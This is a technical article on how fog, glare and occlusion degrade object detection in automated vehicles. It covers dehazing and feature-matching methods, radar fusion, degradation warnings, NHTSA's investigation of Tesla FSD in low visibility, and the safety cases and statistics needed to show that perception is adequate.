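Software can't measure t, the fraction of the scene's light that reaches the camera, directly from a single photograph, so it has to estimate it. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph, apart from the sky, has a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour. Fog brightens that pixel, so if the darkest value in a patch is 110 and the airlight (the brightness of the fog itself) is 220, the method estimates t at about 0.5. DehazeFormer, a neural network from 2023, instead learns from pairs of clear and foggy images.

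Both methods helped in FogDrive, where the best result at each fog density recovered 40 to 50 per cent of the mAP50 lost to fog. Training on the same fog recovered much more.

Standard measures of image quality did not predict which method would help detection most. PSNR measures how closely an image's pixels match those of the clear image, and SSIM compares the two images' local structure. After Panwar and colleagues fine-tuned DehazeFormer on FogDrive, its PSNR was at least 10 decibels higher than that of the dark channel prior, which means its mean squared error was at least ten times smaller. Yet detection was better with the dark channel prior at 165 and 50 metres, and about equal with the two methods at 100 metres. By SSIM, the dark channel prior's images were worse than the untreated foggy ones. Panwar and colleagues think the exaggerated contrast in these images helps detectors because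 detectors depend more on outlines than on faithful colour.

The comparison gives training on fog an advantage, however, because the detector that processed the restored images had trained only on clear ones. If it had trained on dehazed images, it could have learned to detect objects despite their noise and false colours. The results are good evidence that dehazing can't replace retraining, but they don't show whether doing both would beat retraining alone. Panwar and colleagues also don't report what the dehazers do to clear images, so any harm to detection in good weather is unknown.

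### From IA-YOLO to FogGuard

A better-looking image does not always improve detection, so IA-YOLO, introduced in 2021, trains image restoration and detection together. A small network sets the strength of several filters, including defogging, white balance and sharpening, and YOLOv3 detects objects in the filtered image. Training adjusts the small network to reduce detection errors, so the filters help detection even if they make the image look worse.

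Gharatappeh, Neshatfar and colleagues (2024) questioned whether restoration was necessary. In *FogGuard*, they point out that reconstructing a car requires its colour and shape, while two fog lights at the right height may be enough to detect it. They changed how YOLOv3 was trained instead of restoring the image.

Their method uses two copies of the network. The teacher receives a clear photograph, and the student receives the same photograph with synthetic fog. Training penalises differences between the features that the two copies compute:

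loss = detection loss + λ × average squared difference between their features

The weight λ sets how much the match matters. The student also trains on real foggy photographs in the ordinary way. Only the student runs in the vehicle, so the method adds no computing time there. IA-YOLO took 5.1 times as long in the researchers' own timing.

On 432 real foggy photographs, FogGuard reached an mAP of 69.4 and IA-YOLO 57.8. This comparison favours FogGuard because it trained for 600 passes through the data, while IA-YOLO had only 50 extra passes on foggy images. The teacher, which had trained on clear and real foggy photographs, is a fairer comparison. Over three runs, FogGuard averaged 69.8 and the teacher 65.2. Training with synthetic fog but without matching the features gave only 62.4. On clear photographs, FogGuard scored 90.1 and the teacher 89.1, so there is no sign that FogGuard is less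 accurate in clear weather, although the scores varied by about 5 points between runs.

Gharatappeh and colleagues also found that the distances used to generate synthetic fog affected detection in real fog. When they replaced their estimated distances with IA-YOLO's cruder rule, which treats the centre of every image as the farthest point, the score on real fog fell from 69.8 to 63.3, while the score on clear photographs rose. A developer who tested only on clear or synthetic images could have chosen the version that performs worse in real fog.

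ERUP-YOLO (2025) also tunes image processing together with a detector. In 2025, two of FogGuard's developers helped apply feature matching to RT-DETR, but the modified model did not consistently beat the standard one.

### Which objects does feature matching recover?

Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, examined how feature matching affects individual objects. The training used 1,500 BDD100K images with three levels of random noise, not fog. At one intermediate stage of the network, the student learned to match the features a teacher computed from the clean image. Scores are mAP50-95.

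| Detector | Test images | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | noisy, used during development | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| YOLO11s | noisy, previously unused | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| YOLO11s | ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| RT-DETR-L | noisy | 0.234 | 0.251 |

The gain on ACDC is encouraging because neither version had trained on its images. But both had trained on noisy images, so the comparison doesn't show that matching beats ordinary training on clean images. For RT-DETR-L, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.005 to 0.039, so there may be no gain.

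The average also hides new misses. YOLO11s found 8,091 objects when trained without matching. When trained with it, the detector missed 976 of these, or 12 per cent, but found others that it had missed before. Most of the recovered objects were ones the teacher had detected in the clean image. The student recovered 42 per cent of the missed objects in this group but only 6 per cent of the rest. Before replacing a vehicle's detector, a developer would need to check which objects the new one misses that the old one found, since they could include pedestrians close to the car.

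The detector trained without feature matching computes some features unrelated to the teacher's. Pham added these to the features of the detector trained with matching, around each lost object, and recovered 129 of the 976 lost detections. A random change of the same size recovered 42, so feature matching had evidently discarded some useful information. A vehicle couldn't use this procedure because it requires knowing where the object is. None of the training methods based on the idea reliably beat plain feature matching.

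### Radar and lidar in fog

Radar avoids most of the problem because fog droplets are too small to scatter much of its signal. Car radar at 77 gigahertz uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, at least 100 times smaller.

Lidar has no such advantage. Its infrared light has a wavelength of 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light. The light must also travel through the fog to the object and back:

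share of signal left = exp(−2βd)

At a visibility of 50 metres, a lidar pulse that travels to a car 25 metres away and back keeps 5 per cent of its clear-air strength, while a camera receives 22 per cent of the light coming from the car. Droplets near the sensor also reflect the pulse, which can create false points. In FogDrive's densest fog, the simulated lidar recorded almost nothing beyond 36 metres.

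Panwar and colleagues added a forward-facing radar to BEVFusion and measured mAP again.

| Sensors | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.655 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.663 |
| Gain | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

The gain from adding radar was smallest in the thickest fog, where it should have been largest if radar were making up for what the other sensors lose. One reason may be that the radar's field of view covered only 43 per cent of the labelled vehicles in range. CARLA's radar also doesn't simulate how strongly each object reflects radar waves, which fusion methods often rely on.

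Even the small gain is uncertain. The version with radar trained for 13 more epochs than the researchers describe for the version without it, which could explain part of the improvement. They also assumed on physical grounds that radar works in fog and left the radar data free of fog, so the experiment can't test that assumption. They report no results for clear air.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

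Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explaining that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio) once camera software had improved. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be the way to general self-driving. Musk has also argued that extra sensors create conflicts, because the software has to decide which one to use when their readings differ.

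A second sensor can indeed make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera's estimate of a car's sideways position is typically off by 0.2 metres and a radar's by 0.6. If their errors are independent, a plain average is off by √(0.2² + 0.6²) / 2, or 0.32 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. Weighting each sensor by 1/error² avoids this and gives

combined error = 1 / √(1/0.2² + 1/0.6²) = 0.19 metres

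The radar hardly helps in clear air, but if fog increases the camera's error to 1.2 metres, combining the two sensors reduces the error to 0.54 metres. This benefit depends on software that has an accurate estimate of each sensor's error and adjusts the weight given to each sensor as the fog thickens.

False objects are harder to handle. Radar signals reflect from bridges and overhead signs, and a car that brakes for these reflections can be hit from behind. But ignoring radar whenever the camera detects nothing would discard it in the fog where it is most useful.

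The fusion results give only limited support for radar. In FogDrive, adding radar raised scores at every fog density, so it didn't act as noise, but the gain was only about one point. Extra sensors didn't always help. TransFusion-L, which uses lidar alone, had higher best scores at all three densities than BEVFusion with lidar and cameras, though it also trained for more passes. Panwar and colleagues did not compare cameras alone with cameras plus radar, the comparison most relevant to Tesla's decision.

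The argument that cameras are enough because people drive by sight is weaker in fog, which also hides objects from human eyes. US regulators are investigating crashes of Tesla's system in poor visibility. Fog significantly impairs lidar, although Jalopnik argues for extra sensors on the grounds that such conditions have little effect on radar or lidar.

### Glare and hidden objects

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fog or noise. For sun glare, the evidence on training comes from Pettersen and Zhu's cone detector and from GLARE. The cone detector work involved only simulated flare, and part of the gain in GLARE may be due to cameras and signs that also appeared in the training data.

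Image restoration could reduce veiling glare, but it can't bring back detail where pixels have saturated. Feature matching needs pairs of images with and without glare, which are scarce. Radar doesn't depend on daylight, as Perez and colleagues' night tests confirmed, but it can't read a stop sign or tell a red light from a green one.

Detections lost to occlusion are even harder to recover. Training on partly hidden pedestrians may teach a detector to recognise them by head and shoulders, but none of these remedy studies measured that. Restoration software can only invent what is behind a van. Feature matching would give the teacher an image of the whole pedestrian and the student an image of only the van, which would train the student to report pedestrians without evidence. A van's metal body blocks radar too, so a car approaching a completely hidden stop sign needs a stored map or a camera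 in another position.

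## Can a vehicle tell that it no longer sees well enough?

No remedy recovers every lost detection, so a vehicle also has to detect when it can no longer see well enough for its speed. This function, called degradation detection, warns the driver or restricts driving when the sensors become unreliable. The object detector's own output is little help, because the detector returns an empty list of boxes both for an empty road and for one with a pedestrian it has missed.

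In fog, an empty detection list is weaker evidence that the road is clear. Suppose 1 in every 100 images of a crossing contains a pedestrian. With a recall of 0.95, the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 20, so about 1 in 2,000 of the images with no detection contains a pedestrian. If fog lowers recall to 0.25, this rises to about 1 in 130. The risk is about 15 times higher, but the planner receives the same empty list. It can slow the vehicle in response only if it has other evidence that recall has fallen.

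### Checking the image

Lane markings can provide such evidence. Suppose a marking differs from the asphalt by 60 brightness levels at 10 metres and by only 18 at 30 metres. If the paint is the same at both distances, the extra 20 metres of fog must have removed the rest of the difference. By the fog equation,

18 / 60 = exp(−20β)

so β is 0.06 per metre and visibility is 50 metres.

This method fails on unmarked or snow-covered roads, and worn paint distorts the result. At night, headlights light the nearer marking more strongly, which looks like fog. The estimate also covers only the air between 10 and 30 metres ahead, so the car may be almost inside a fog bank before the figure changes. Software can detect glare by counting saturated pixels, but stray light can wash out a pedestrian without saturating any pixels.

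A blocked-camera check looks for patches of the image that stay unchanged for several seconds of driving, which are probably dirt on the lens. Mud covering only 0.4 per cent of the image can hide a car 50 metres ahead, but a check that ignores patches smaller than 5 per cent would miss the mud. Lowering that limit would cause more false alarms, for example from a black night sky, which also hardly changes.

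None of these checks detects that a parked van is blocking a stop sign, because the image is sharp and the camera is working. Separate software would have to work out which parts of the road the van hides.

### Falling confidence

A detector's average confidence score can rise as detection gets worse, so a vehicle can't rely on a falling average to warn it. Suppose a detector gives five cars scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35, an average of 0.64. Fog lowers the two highest scores to 0.86 and 0.78 and pushes the other three below the vehicle's threshold. The remaining two scores average 0.82, although the detector has lost three of the five cars. Expected calibration error (ECE) also leaves out the objects a detector misses.

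Following one object over time is more informative. As a car closes in on the vehicle ahead, the detector's confidence score for that vehicle should normally rise. If the score falls, or if the box disappears while the vehicle should still be in view, something is probably wrong. This works only for objects the detector has found at least once.

### When four of five detectors see the sign

Another approach is to run several detectors on the same image and measure how much they disagree. Ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation of their confidence scores:

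σ = √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / n )

Here pᵢ is the score from detector i, p̄ is the mean score and n is the number of detectors. The table gives the result for five detectors that each score a stop sign at either 0.93 or 0.

| Detectors that find the sign | Mean score | Disagreement (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

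If the detectors stop detecting the sign one after another as fog thickens, their disagreement rises to 0.46, then falls back to zero once they all miss it. An alarm set at 0.30 would sound in moderate fog and stop in the thickest fog. On the faster NIST road drive, disagreement was zero while all five detectors missed the sign.

The mean score doesn't solve the problem, because it is zero both when every detector misses a sign and when there is no sign. Disagreement also can't distinguish a miss from a false detection. If one detector reports a sign and four don't, σ is 0.37 whether the four missed a real sign or the one mistook a poster for a sign.

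How often all five detectors miss the same sign depends on whether their misses have a shared cause. If each detector independently misses 30 per cent of signs, all five will miss the same sign 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). But if fog hides 20 per cent of the signs and each detector independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30 per cent overall, yet all five miss the same sign about 20 per cent of the time, over 80 times as often. Detectors that share a camera and similar training images are likely to share many of their misses.

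Disagreement between the detectors can still indicate fog if other objects are nearby. The detectors may differ on a car at 30 metres even when they all miss one at 60. On an empty road, they may all detect nothing, so disagreement may not reveal the fog.

### A radar echo without a box

Sensors that work differently are less likely to miss the same object. If radar shows something moving 60 metres ahead but the camera software returns no box, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. The conflict is harder to interpret when the object is stationary, because the echo may come from an overhead sign. In thick fog, cameras and lidar can both miss an object, which leaves no conflict to detect.

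*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can judge what each sensor can see. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice test questions based on real drives with cameras, lidar and radar, including drives in fog, rain and snow. Some questions are about whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable to a given sensor, and others are about which sensor gives the most reliable view or whether the sensors agree.

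The models were poor at judging what each sensor could detect. Many chose a cautious action when visibility was bad, but they often couldn't identify where the danger was or which path was safe. A model can score well on caution by always slowing down, so a high score is weak evidence that it detected the fog.

Yan and colleagues gave the models lidar and radar data as overhead pictures, a format that is probably rare in the training data of general-purpose models. Software built to compare sensor readings directly might do better. People checked the questions, but AI models produced the original judgements of what each sensor could see, so some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself.

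### How many false alarms?

Dangerous visibility is rare, so most warnings can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 hours, one of them in dangerous fog, and its warning is on for 95 per cent of the foggy minutes and 1 per cent of the others. That gives 57 minutes of justified warnings and about 600 minutes of false ones, so less than a tenth of the warning time is justified. To raise that share to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

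Drivers may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, and a vehicle that brakes at every false alarm creates a new hazard. Raising the alarm threshold reduces both problems but makes correct warnings later or rarer. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Neither rate can be worked out from studies such as that of Mahin and colleagues, who did not test whether a vehicle could have noticed the loss of accuracy.

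### How early must the warning come?

After a warning, a vehicle can slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. If it is travelling at 100 km/h when fog reduces how far away it can detect obstacles to 25 metres, it should slow to 47 km/h or less on a dry road, or 32 km/h or less on a wet one with a friction coefficient of 0.25. These limits come from the stopping-distance formula with a reaction time of 1 second. The table shows how far the vehicle travels during each response. The driver's times are assumptions for illustration.

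| Response at 100 km/h | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 47 km/h, braking gently (3 m/s²) | 4.9 | 100 |
| Hand over to a driver watching the road | 2 | 56 |
| Hand over to a driver looking elsewhere | 8 | 222 |
| Stop, braking gently (3 m/s²) | 9.3 | 129 |
| Stop, braking hard (7 m/s²) | 4.0 | 55 |

Slowing down should usually come first because it makes the other responses safer. It needs no decision from the driver, and at 47 km/h the vehicle travels 13 metres during each further second of delay instead of 28. Slowing to that speed still takes 100 metres, so a vehicle that recognises the fog only after entering it will spend several seconds going too fast to stop safely.

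Handing control to the driver does not slow the car, and the driver may see no better than the camera. A handover also depends on the driver's attention, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly. A level 2 driver is supposed to be supervising already, but the system's designers can't count on everyone responding within two seconds.

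A level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe stop without a driver's help. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog risks a collision from behind, and pulling onto the shoulder requires the vehicle to see the shoulder. The vehicle should therefore start looking for a place to stop while visibility is still falling.

A warning has to come early enough for the driver to stop. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is heading for a stationary obstacle on a dry road, and the driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes hard. A warning 3 seconds before the expected impact leaves just enough room to stop. With 2 seconds of warning, the car hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h, and with 1 second, it hits at full speed.

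### The US investigation of Tesla

The timing of alerts is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 driver-assistance system. Tesla added a degradation detection system through a software update when it began dropping radar in mid-2021.

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

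On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. A new document with the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives totals of 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency must complete this stage before it can seek a recall.

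The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024 it was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it was the degradation detection system's failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where FSD again failed to detect the problem or gave too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check for disappearing bounding boxes might have caught some of the lost vehicles, but not those FSD never detected.

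Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It might not have prevented those three, and it apparently would have made no difference in the other six.

Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that failures occurred before and after software updates. NHTSA is more cautious. It has concerns about the original and updated systems, but in March 2026 it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

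### What has the agency asked for?

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for many of the figures needed to judge a warning system. These include counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed conditions for two versions of Tesla's software, and maximum detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after an obscuring condition comes into view, how soon FSD alerts the driver, and how long the driver then has before it disengages.

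In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow alert is less annoying when it is a false alarm, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and any studies of how the change affected drivers. It also asks for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

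The letter's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions the vehicle can't clear for itself. NHTSA notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may overcome darkness. Ordinary night driving may therefore fall outside the definition, even though night caused much larger losses than fog in the ACDC tests.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The August deadline still applied to the questions on mileage, detection distances, alert times and warning accuracy. By early December 2026, no answers had been published, and no recall or closure of the case had been reported. Any answers may stay confidential, since Land Line found that nearly all of the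 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were fully redacted or were redaction requests from Tesla.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's main defence in disputes over FSD is that the driver is responsible. Newsday, covering a separate investigation, reports that Tesla argues it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

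Tesla has been less careful in its publicity. NHTSA quotes a company post stating that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk stating that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asks whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has.

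In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes, according to NHTSA's summary. If this means the network receives the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve small differences in brightness that image processing would remove. It still couldn't recover detail from saturated pixels or remove stray light.

Tesla reports far fewer serious collisions per mile with FSD engaged. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures don't separate fog or glare from clear weather. If drivers tend to switch FSD off in fog, the FSD miles will also include less driving in the most dangerous weather.

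### What nine crashes cannot establish

The case provides little evidence about YOLO, DETR or RT-DETR, because Tesla's network isn't public and nobody outside the company can tell whether it fails in the same way. A driver also supervises FSD, so each crash depended on what the driver did as well as on what the cameras recorded. The agency has raised concerns about the system but has not found a defect.

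Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven. If FSD covered 10 million miles in poor visibility over the period, the rate would be one crash per 1.1 million miles, or one per 11 million if it covered 100 million. Either rate would need to be compared with that of human drivers in the same conditions. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

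Crash reports also leave out drives on which a driver saw a warning, slowed down and avoided a crash. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis, so complaints don't provide accounts of near misses either.

In its July letter, the agency asks for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather. To find how many miles were driven in fog or glare, Tesla or the agency would have to match the journeys with weather records or with the cars' estimates of visibility, which are unreliable if the alleged defect is real.

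## What would show that perception is safe enough in these conditions?

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its manufacturer can build an assurance case, often called a safety case, to show that the vehicle's perception is safe enough. The case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicle will stop for stop signs in fog, and its evidence is that the detector's mAP50 hardly changed on real foggy photographs, as with YOLO11m on ACDC. The manufacturer must also show that the fog in the photographs was as thick as the fog on the road, that the detector finds signs as well as it finds cars, and that it finds them early enough for the vehicle to brake. The ACDC results support none of these claims, because the dataset has no visibility measurements and the test included no signs.

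A narrower claim is easier to test. For example, the manufacturer could claim that on a dry road, with visibility of at least 100 metres, the vehicle stops before an unobstructed stop sign from any speed up to 40 km/h in at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches. An assessor can check each condition and look for cases that would disprove the claim, such as faded signs or a software update made after the tests.

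### A blinded camera is not a broken one

A camera facing a low sun may miss a pedestrian even when it is working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, where nothing has failed but the system's performance isn't good enough. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, doesn't cover them because it deals with faults such as a failed chip.

Under ISO 21448, developers identify triggering conditions, such as glare, fog or a partly hidden pedestrian, and work out what each could make the vehicle do. They then reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The standard sets no minimum detection distance, so developers have to justify their own limit for the remaining risk.

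ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies a similar approach to machine learning, including how training data is chosen and checked. If the operational design domain (ODD) includes fog but the training images contain almost none, the developer would have to explain why that is acceptable. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition dates from 2023, covers the safety case itself. It lists topics the developer must address, including weather, lighting and what the sensors can't see, but sets no pass marks for them. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

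### What the rules required in late 2026

The most specific legal wording on these conditions is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its original text includes "low sunlight glaring cameras" among the critical scenarios, and lists fog, rain, shadows and missed detections among the hazards that can occur without a fault. It also allows a vehicle to lower its maximum speed in bad conditions. The EU has since amended the regulation, most recently in March 2026.

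The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. The meaning of "overall" is open to dispute, so a vehicle that was safer than human drivers in clear weather but more dangerous in fog might pass if the assessor averaged the two risks.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted GTR No. 26, a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human driver, and that their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*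 (2026) describes the draft as centred on the safety case instead of a single performance figure.

The adoption of GTR No. 26 didn't change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory has to bring such rules into its own system but can decline if it gives reasons. A parallel text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it was still a draft in early December 2026.

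Both UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers can therefore choose suitable tests, but two of them could define "detected in fog" very differently. At an October meeting listed on the site, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provisions for assessing them.

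In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and the update may cover safety cases and test methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA has also applied to renew its compulsory crash reports for automated and level 2 systems. These reports provide evidence only after a crash.

### The same mAP for a parked car and a pedestrian ahead

Average precision gives every object in a class the same weight. Suppose a test contains 100 pedestrians, 90 on the pavement and 10 in the vehicle's lane. One detector misses 10 people on the pavement, and another misses all 10 in the lane. If neither produces false boxes, both have an average precision of 0.90.

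Averaging over classes can also hide a loss on pedestrians if there is an equal gain on parked cars. The score leaves out distance too, although a detector that misses every car beyond 60 metres may be adequate in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

Detection over time matters as much as detection in single images. Suppose a camera records 50 images of a stop sign, one at each metre from 50 down to 1. Two detectors each find the sign in 30 images. Detector A finds it in every image from 30 metres down to 1, while Detector B finds it in 18 scattered images between 48 and 13 metres, then in every image from 12 metres down to 1.

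| Detector | Images with the sign detected | Recall | First detection (m) | First stable detection (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.60 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 0.60 | 48 | 12 |

Recall doesn't distinguish detectors A and B, and the distance of first detection ranks the wrong one higher. Vassilev and colleagues were right to require that confidence stay above the threshold once it has passed it. Pettersen and Zhu also argue that mAP doesn't capture robustness, but their measure uses single images, so it wouldn't detect the difference between A and B either.

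### Reporting the range of first stable detection

A more useful figure is the range of first stable detection. This is the distance from which the system keeps detecting an object until the vehicle reaches it, with no gap longer than a stated limit. The limit should be a gap length that the vehicle's tracking software has been shown to bridge.

Researchers should report this range separately for each kind of object, condition and speed. Each category should be as specific as "pedestrian in a dark coat, fog with 50 metres of visibility, 30 km/h", because "pedestrian, fog" is too vague to use. Speed matters partly because a faster vehicle travels farther between camera images and the images have more motion blur. If the camera takes 30 images a second, the vehicle travels 0.46 metres between images at 50 km/h and 0.93 metres at 100 km/h.

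A report should give the detection range exceeded in, say, 95 or 99 per cent of encounters, not only the average, and count an object that the system never detects as a range of zero. Suppose stable detection begins at 30 metres on average, but at only 12 metres in one encounter out of 20. On a dry road, a vehicle with a one-second reaction time can stop within 30 metres from 53 km/h. At that speed it travels almost 15 metres before braking, so in the late encounters it would hit the object at full speed.

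Researchers should report the detection range together with the number of false detections at the same confidence threshold, because lowering the threshold lengthens the range but can cause phantom braking. They should also record where the object first came into view, so that they don't mistake a sign hidden behind a van for a detector failure.

Some newer systems use a single network for the whole driving task and may not produce boxes. At the October UN meeting, Japan said it is difficult to see how these end-to-end systems reach decisions. For such systems, testers could instead measure how far the vehicle is from the object when it begins sustained braking.

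### From detection range to a speed limit

If D is the range of first stable detection, the vehicle's stopping distance must not exceed D. Solving the stopping-distance formula from the NIST study for the speed s in km/h gives

s = 125f × ( √( (r / 3.6)² + 4D / (250f) ) − r / 3.6 )

where r is the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient. With D at 12 metres, about the distance at which the NIST detectors recovered behind the ambulance, and a reaction time of one second, the limit is 28 km/h on a dry road (f = 0.75) and 20 km/h on a wet one (f = 0.25). As a check, at 28 km/h the vehicle travels 7.8 metres before braking and 4.2 metres while braking, which adds up to 12.

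| Range of first stable detection (m) | Limit on a dry road (km/h) | Limit on a wet road (km/h) | Limit with gentle braking, 3 m/s² (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 | 20 | 22 |
| 25 | 47 | 32 | 35 |
| 50 | 74 | 48 | 52 |
| 100 | 113 | 71 | 78 |

Doubling the range less than doubles the permitted speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The first two limits have no margin, since they require an emergency stop that ends exactly at the object.

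Using the first stable detection instead of the first detection can lower the speed limit a great deal. In the NIST run with a tree in a storm, the mean score first passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres but stayed above it only from about 8 metres. On a wet road, detection at 19.55 metres would permit 27 km/h, while detection at about 8 metres would permit only 15 km/h.

A vehicle also needs time to confirm a detection. An evaluator can see from the full recording that detection was stable from 12 metres, but the planner doesn't have the later images when the first box appears. If it waits for 10 images at 30 per second, the reaction time grows by a third of a second, and the dry-road limit falls from 28 to 24 km/h.

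These limits are for stationary objects. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the automated car has 8 metres to stop, however far the detector can see. An oncoming car also reduces the distance available for stopping because it is moving closer.

### A million combinations

To use such limits, a manufacturer needs to know the detection range in every condition within the ODD. With ten levels each, six factors such as fog, rain, light, sun direction, degree of occlusion and object colour give a million combinations.

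A simulator can run a million approaches. At four seconds each, they would take one computer 46 days, or 50 computers about one day. But a seventh factor with ten levels raises the time on one computer to over a year, and an eighth raises it to almost 13 years. On a test track, at five minutes per approach, even the original million would take nine and a half years without a break.

Testers need far fewer runs if each pair of levels only has to occur together once. With six factors at ten levels each, about 120 well-chosen runs are enough. These would include thick fog with darkness, and darkness with a half-hidden sign, but might not include all three together.

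### Why 3,000 encounters?

Testing every combination is unnecessary for a claim about how often the system fails. Suppose its true failure rate is p per encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

After about 3,000 encounters without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, claiming a rate below p with the same confidence takes about 3 / p encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 encounters in total to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and with two failures about 6,300. The tester has to decide in advance when to stop, because someone who continues until the results look good will sometimes pass an unsafe system.

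Independent test cases are hard to obtain. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, and they may show only one pedestrian. Three thousand simulated approaches to the same model of a stop sign are also weak evidence about signs in general, because a detector that handles that model well will probably do so every time.

The encounters must also come from the conditions the claim covers. If 1 per cent of them are in fog, 3,000 encounters include only 30 foggy ones. Thirty foggy encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate in fog is below about 1 in 10. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 in fog, the tester needs 3,000 foggy encounters without a failure, and another 3,000 for glare and for each other condition with its own claim.

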